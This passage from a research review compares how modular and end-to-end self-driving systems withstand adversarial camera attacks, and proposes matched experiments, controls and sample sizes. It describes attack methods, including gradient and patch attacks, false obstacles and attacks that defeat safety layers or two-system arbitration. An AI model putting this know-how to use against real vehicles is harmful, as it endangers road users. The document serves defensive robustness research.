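Ljungbergh and colleagues didn't attack the cameras. UniAD predicts occupied areas from the same images as its path, so an attack that hides a pedestrian could also remove the pedestrian from the occupancy prediction, leaving the correction with nothing to steer around. An attack that adds a false obstacle could make the correction swerve unnecessarily. The camera noise that made UniAD lose most of the road users it tracked probably damages the occupancy prediction too, since tracking and occupancy prediction start from the same grid of features.

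The correction could still help against a narrower attack. In the earlier toy example, the attacker weakened the car's braking but left the pedestrian's box unchanged. If the occupancy prediction still showed her too, the correction could move the path away from her. An adaptive attacker would have to change both the occupancy prediction and the path. A correction based on a separate lidar would make this harder.

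### A layer that brakes when in doubt

A test that counts only collisions favours layers that brake too much. *VaViM and VaVAM* (2025), which also uses the NeuroNCAP simulator, notes that the simulator's scores don't adequately measure whether a car completes its route or drives as intended. A car that braked at every shadow would avoid the stationary vehicles and get full marks for those scenes, even if it was unusable in traffic.

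InterFuser suggests that a safety layer may reduce collisions but make the car run out of time more often. Its controller sets the car's speed using detected boxes, a simple forecast of their movement and hand-written objectives. On 36 long routes through dense traffic, Jaeger and colleagues report that InterFuser hit other vehicles 1.14 times per kilometre, compared with 2.45 for TransFuser. But it ran out of time 0.52 times per kilometre, the highest rate of any system in the comparison, while TransFuser's rate was 0.06. The two agents differ in other ways, so the controller may not explain all of the difference in results.

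An attacker can exploit such caution by making the layer detect an obstacle that isn't there, or by placing harmless objects like those in *Too Afraid to Drive*. A layer meant to prevent collisions can therefore cause more needless stops under attack.

### A second driving system in the car

In Nvidia's architecture, a classical stack and a learned model each produce a complete plan, and an arbitration layer chooses between them. This goes further than adding a few rules, because if one plan is bad, the other is available.

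The protection depends on how the arbitration works and on whether both systems fail together. Suppose one attack can hide a pedestrian from either system, and another can make either system stop for a pedestrian who isn't there, each with a hypothetical success rate of 30%.

| Arbitration | Car misses a real pedestrian | Car stops for a false one |
|---|---|---|
| Brake if either system brakes, independent failures | 9% | 51% |
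| Brake only if both systems brake, independent failures | 51% | 9% |
| Either rule, systems that always fail together | 30% | 30% |

With independent failures, the first rule greatly reduces missed pedestrians but makes needless stops more common. The second rule does the opposite. If both systems always fail together, the second system adds no protection. Two networks that use the same camera won't necessarily fail on the same pattern, since attacks often transfer poorly, but an adaptive attacker can optimise one pattern against both. Separate sensors would make such an attack harder. No experiment described so far attacks a production car with this kind of arbitration, so it is unclear which row a real car would most resemble.

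## Experiments that would settle the question

Existing experiments either attack only one kind of system or compare systems that differ in far more than their architecture. No published study seems to have tested a modular stack and an end-to-end policy in the same scenes, with the same sensors, against equally strong attacks, although three papers from 2026 appear at first to do so.

### Comparisons that already exist

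Kapse compares the two architectures directly, but the paper is a literature review and includes no driving experiments or attacks. It collects published results for ten systems. The result for Boss, which won a 2007 robot race, is that it completed a 60-mile course, while the result for UniAD is a planning error in metres and the result for TransFuser is a CARLA driving score. Kapse warns that these results aren't directly comparable. Kapse also proposes twelve yes-or-no questions for choosing an architecture, none about attackers, and lists fair protocols for comparing the two designs as an open problem.

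Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, attacked two small physical robot cars that ran the same network, which picks a point on the road for a simple controller to steer towards. One car was 18% more susceptible to falsified steering commands, which bypass the network. Researchers who put a different architecture on each car could easily mistake such a difference for an effect of the architecture.

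Their protocol is worth copying. Each run had five seconds of normal driving and eight seconds of attack, and they made ten runs per attack. They also ran the cars without an attack and with sham attacks, which go through the same procedure but alter nothing.

The gradient attack also needed a control with random noise. It started from random noise of up to about 57 levels out of 255 per colour value, then took ten steps that could move each value by only about 6 levels in total, so most of the pattern was random. That noise alone might explain much of the steering error. The attack also ran on the car's own computer and cut its frame rate by 68.5%, but lag probably explains little of the error, because attacks that only slowed the software hardly affected steering.

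*Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks on a "modular" agent, TransFuser, and a vision-language agent, SimLingo. TransFuser is trained end to end, so neither agent is a modular stack. The table shows how often each attack made the planned path unsafe, for example by taking it off the road. Each range covers two kinds of scene, which differ between the agents.

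| Attack | TransFuser | SimLingo |
|---|---|---|
| PGD (repeated small steps) | 85–92% | 95–97% |
| PerC-AL (colour changes) | 97–99% | 71–73% |
| AFM (the paper's own attack) | 69–88% | 86–87% |
| NCF (natural-looking recolouring) | 7–15% | 25–32% |

SimLingo looks more fragile than TransFuser under the PGD attack, but less fragile under the PerC-AL attack. PerC-AL changed TransFuser's images far more than SimLingo's. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical to the original, the altered images scored about 0.2 for TransFuser and 0.96 for SimLingo. The reversal may therefore reflect a much larger perturbation budget against TransFuser.

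Zeng and colleagues also computed attacks on one agent and tested them on the other. Attacks made for SimLingo worked on TransFuser 3% to 13% of the time, whereas attacks made for TransFuser worked on SimLingo 45% to 51% of the time. SimLingo may be more fragile, or it may have been failing on these images for some other reason, perhaps because they came from a dataset it hadn't trained on. Six very different attacks gave almost the same rate, and one of them, NCF, worked better against SimLingo when computed on TransFuser than on SimLingo itself. Testing SimLingo on the unaltered images, and on randomly altered ones, would help explain the result.

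### Training the stages jointly or separately

The closest thing to a matched test of joint training uses bad weather instead of an attacker. In *The Constant Eye*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to change the appearance of recorded street scenes, for example by adding heavy snow or motion blur, while keeping the road and vehicles almost unchanged. They trained two versions of a camera-only relative of TransFuser, both starting from the same general-purpose image network, DINOv3. Training updated the image network's weights in one version and left them fixed in the other.

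| Image network | Score, original images | Score, new appearances |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the planner | 86.4 | 79.9 |
| Fixed | 86.4 | 84.5 |

The two versions scored equally on the original images, so the comparison is unusually clean. It suggests that joint training can make a planner depend on superficial features of its training images. However, snow isn't designed to exploit a planner's weak points, as an adversarial attack is. A fixed public network could even make attacks easier, because an attacker could compute patterns on it without access to the rest of the car's software. As a first experiment, attacking these two versions would require few resources.

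Any further training on driving images might make an image network less robust, even if the task were only to detect cars, so a drop in robustness after end-to-end training wouldn't settle the question. A better experiment would start with a modular end-to-end planner and train two versions with the same sensors, data, network size and number of training steps. In the joint version, the planning error would adjust every stage. In the separate version, researchers would block the planning gradient at the boundaries between stages, so that each stage learned only from its own errors. They could add a third version in which they train and freeze each stage before starting the next, as a company might when separate teams build the parts.

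The versions should also drive equally well without an attack. If one drives better, researchers can compare copies saved at different points in training that have the same closed-loop score. They should report results for the finished versions too, because stopping the better one early may change its robustness. Networks trained the same way can also differ by chance, so researchers should train each version several times, perhaps five, from different random starting weights. A single run of each would provide little evidence about joint training in general.

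If the joint version is clearly more fragile, that would be the first direct support for the gradient argument against end-to-end training. If it is less fragile, that would support the opposite argument, that a planner trained with imperfect perception learns to tolerate its errors. To show that the two versions are about equally fragile, researchers would need to choose a margin in advance, say five percentage points, and collect enough runs to rule out a larger difference.

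### Passing boxes or query features

A second experiment would keep one perception network fixed and change only what it passes to the planner. One planner would receive query features, and another would receive decoded boxes, speeds, confidence scores and lane lines. Researchers would train each planner on its own inputs, keeping the network size and data the same.

Ordinary modular stacks differ from the query-feature design in several ways at once, so two more versions would help to explain any difference:

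| What the planner receives | What the version tests |
|---|---|
| Full query features | The usual modular end-to-end design |
| Query features squeezed to as many numbers as a box has | Whether a narrow connection is enough |
| All decoded boxes with their scores | Whether a fixed physical meaning helps |
| Boxes after a score threshold and a tracker | Whether the hand-written filters help |

If the planner with full query features had a fragility of 30 points and the one with plain boxes had 15, that would favour modular stacks. But if the squeezed features also gave 15 points, the benefit would come from passing less information, which an end-to-end design could do without boxes. If fragility fell only with the filtered boxes, the improvement would come from the tracker.

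Lower fragility with full query features than with filtered boxes would favour end-to-end policies. This could happen if the features carried cues that the boxes omit and that survive the attack, such as a pedestrian's shadow. Researchers should also report how each planner drives without an attack, because losing such cues may make the planner that uses boxes drive worse.

Researchers could also use the query-feature planner for the test proposed earlier, in which the attacker tries to change the planned path while keeping the decoded boxes almost unchanged.

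### Adding and removing the safety layer

Researchers could then test all four combinations of joint or separate training with boxes or query features, each with the same safety layer on and off, for a total of eight systems. The layer needs the same inputs in every system, such as a map and the output of a separate lidar detector. If it used each system's own detections, its quality would vary with the architecture.

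The invented figures below show why this matters. They give the increase in collisions under each system's worst attack.

| Design | Layer off | Layer on |
|---|---|---|
| Separate training, boxes | 12 points | 4 points |
| Joint training, query features | 24 points | 5 points |

These results would mean that a modular design is much harder to attack, but that a company with a good safety layer would gain little from switching to one. If the safety layer helped the modular design much more than the end-to-end design, the modular design's advantage would be larger in the finished car. Joint training and query features change together in this table, so testing the other four systems would show which of them caused the difference.

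The attacker has to know about the layer and be allowed to attack the inputs it relies on, within the agreed budget. Otherwise the layer could look effective only because nobody tried to get past it, as may have happened with TCP's GPS rule.

### Making the attacks equally strong

The same pixel limit and attack code don't guarantee equally strong attacks. In *Off the Rails*, an older method called DP-Attacker differed from DERAIL only in its objective but did much less damage, cutting the four planners' scores by 16% to 34%. An experimenter who used the better objective on one architecture and the worse one on the other could reverse the ranking.

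Each system should face an adaptive attack designed for it, in three forms. In the white-box form, the attacker has all the weights and rules, and replaces any threshold or tracker that blocks the gradient with a smooth substitute. In the black-box form, the attacker gets the same number of queries for each system, and each query is one complete simulated drive. In the third form, the attacker uses printable patches that are fixed before the drive.

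Equal effort is harder to define than an equal number of queries, but researchers could give each attacking team the same computing time and working days, then have the teams swap systems. They should also keep adding optimisation steps until the damage levels off. If they stop while it is still rising, the result depends as much on the strength of the attack as on the robustness of the system.

Wong and colleagues propose a public leaderboard in CARLA where some teams submit attacks and others submit more robust agents. This would help because teams with a reason to break each system would keep trying after its designers had finished. But a less popular system could look robust only because few teams had attacked it, so the organisers would need to direct some of the effort towards such systems.

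Researchers can detect weak attacks by testing each system with attacks designed for the other. If a pattern computed on the end-to-end policy harms the modular stack more than the pattern designed for the modular stack does, the latter attack is too weak. Researchers should then use the stronger result and improve the weaker attack before comparing the systems.

### Outcomes and controls

The tests should run in closed loop and record collisions, lane departures, missed signals, needless stops and arrivals at the wrong destination separately, because which attack looks more damaging can depend on the failure measured. Zeng and colleagues attacked SimLingo in closed loop on ten routes, altering one frame in every ten. NCF, the weakest attack on SimLingo's planned paths, reduced route completion to zero because the car stopped and never moved again, but it caused no collisions. Their own attack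 let the car complete 17% of the route on average but caused 1.5 collisions per route.

Researchers also need a rule for when a stop counts as needless. They could count any stop of more than three seconds when a safe driver would have continued.

Each system also needs a few runs that are not real attacks:

- The same scene without a patch gives the baseline.
- A random patch of the same size, colours and position shows how much harm any strange object causes.
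- Blank camera images show whether the planner uses its cameras at all, since one that relies on ego status can look robust for that reason.
- A sham attack runs the attack software but leaves the images unchanged, which reveals any harm from delays.

A car fed blank camera images in a closed-loop test should fail quickly. If it drives almost as well as it does with normal images, the scenes are too easy to test a camera attack.

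### How many drives

Suppose researchers expect collisions in 10% of attacked drives with one system and 20% with the other. They want an 80% chance of detecting that gap, and at most a 5% chance of reporting a gap when none exists. With p₁ and p₂ as the two rates and p̄ as their average, each system needs about

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

runs. Here p̄ is 0.15, the top line is (0.990 + 0.420)², or about 1.99, and dividing by 0.1² gives 199 runs for each system.

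Smaller gaps take many more runs to detect. Telling a rate of 10% from 15% takes 686 runs per system. Harder scenes also require more runs for a gap of the same size, because rates near the middle of the range vary more. Telling 30% from 40% takes 356 runs per system. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* reports roughly these closed-loop collision rates for SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive before their extra training.

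Fragility is the increase in collision rate under attack, so both systems also need to be tested without an attack. If both collide in 2% of runs without one, distinguishing an increase of 8 percentage points from an increase of 18 takes about 227 runs per system in each condition.

These figures assume independent runs, and frames from one drive are far from independent. A 30-second drive at 20 frames a second produces 600 images, but neighbouring images are almost identical, and once the car has left its lane, every later frame shows the consequences. Each drive therefore provides only one outcome, collision or no collision.

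Repeated drives on one route are partly dependent too, because they share the same bends, buildings and patch position. If researchers make m runs on each route, the required number grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where ρ measures how alike the outcomes on a route are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With ten runs per route and a ρ of 0.3, the factor is 3.7, so 199 runs become about 740, spread over 74 routes. However often researchers repeat a single route, it can't be worth more than 1/ρ, or about 3.3, independent runs. The single route in *AD²* therefore says little about other roads.

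Running both systems on the same routes recovers some of the lost precision, because a difficult route is usually difficult for both. The analysis then has to compare the two outcomes route by route.

Reporting only the worst of several attacks can overstate the damage. If ten equally strong attacks each cause collisions in about 15% of drives, one of them may reach 20% in a test by luck. To avoid this bias, researchers can choose the worst attack on one set of routes and measure its collision rate on another.

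### Where to run the tests

CARLA is the best place to start. It supports closed-loop driving with cameras and lidar, and it provides the true positions of objects, which researchers need to train the separate stages of a modular stack. All agents on the CARLA Leaderboard also control vehicles with the same mechanics. However, the camera images are synthetic.

CARLA has few modular stacks. Wong and colleagues list nine Leaderboard entries with open code, none of which is a conventional modular stack. They describe Apollo and Autoware as much harder to use, because researchers have to supply the vehicle, sensors and scenarios themselves. The CaRINA agent, a hybrid that Kapse discusses, might be a more convenient starting point. It combines modular perception and control with a learned path planner, which researchers could replace with a hand-written one without changing the rest.

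Bench2Drive runs in CARLA and divides its test into 220 short routes. This comes close to providing the 199 independent runs, but groups of routes share the same type of traffic situation, so the effective number is smaller. Zeng and colleagues used only ten routes, so a car that gets stuck on 60% of them and one that gets stuck on 70% differ by a single route.

NAVSIM has real camera images and many more scenes. Wang and colleagues report 12,146 in its main test, enough to screen attacks and compare training methods without much computation. But it scores a single planned path, so it can't test two protections that both sides claim: that a tracker would ignore a brief error, or that the next plan would correct it. A harder version adds 4,164 synthetic scenes and traffic that reacts to the car, but it has only 244 real scenes, which limits the number of independent results.

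HUGSIM rebuilds recorded streets in three dimensions and renders new camera images as the car moves, so it offers closed-loop driving with more realistic images than CARLA. It would suit a test of camera-only planners. However, the rendering can become less accurate as the car moves away from the recorded path, and a successful attack pushes the car off that path. Researchers would need control runs that push the car off course without a patch, to see how much of the later failure comes from the rendering. A stack that depends on lidar would also need realistic lidar data, so systems with several sensors are still easier to compare in CARLA.

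The closed-loop platform in *Driving in Corner Case* could supply difficult traffic, but researchers would have to add a modular stack to it.

### What access to production cars would add

None of these platforms runs the software used in cars on sale. To test those cars, outside researchers would need the network weights, the rules that run after the network and a way to run the complete software in the manufacturer's simulator. They would also need logs of the intermediate outputs and plans, so that if an attack failed, they could tell whether the network had resisted it, a rule had blocked it or the patch had never been clear enough in the image.

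Testing a car from the outside is easier to arrange but much less informative. A team with a test track can count how often a patch makes the car brake, but it can make only a few attempts, and it can't compute the adaptive attack needed for a useful lower bound on the car's vulnerability.

Comparing one company's modular car with another's end-to-end car wouldn't show why one was harder to attack, because too much else would differ. Comparing Tesla's FSD before and after version 12, which replaced much of the hand-written code, could be a closer match, because some cars ran both versions with the same cameras. Tesla probably also changed its training data and much else, though.

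Nvidia's two-system architecture might allow an even better test. If both systems can use the same sensors, engineers could switch off the arbitration and attack each system separately on the same road. They could then switch the arbitration back on and measure how often one pattern defeats both systems.
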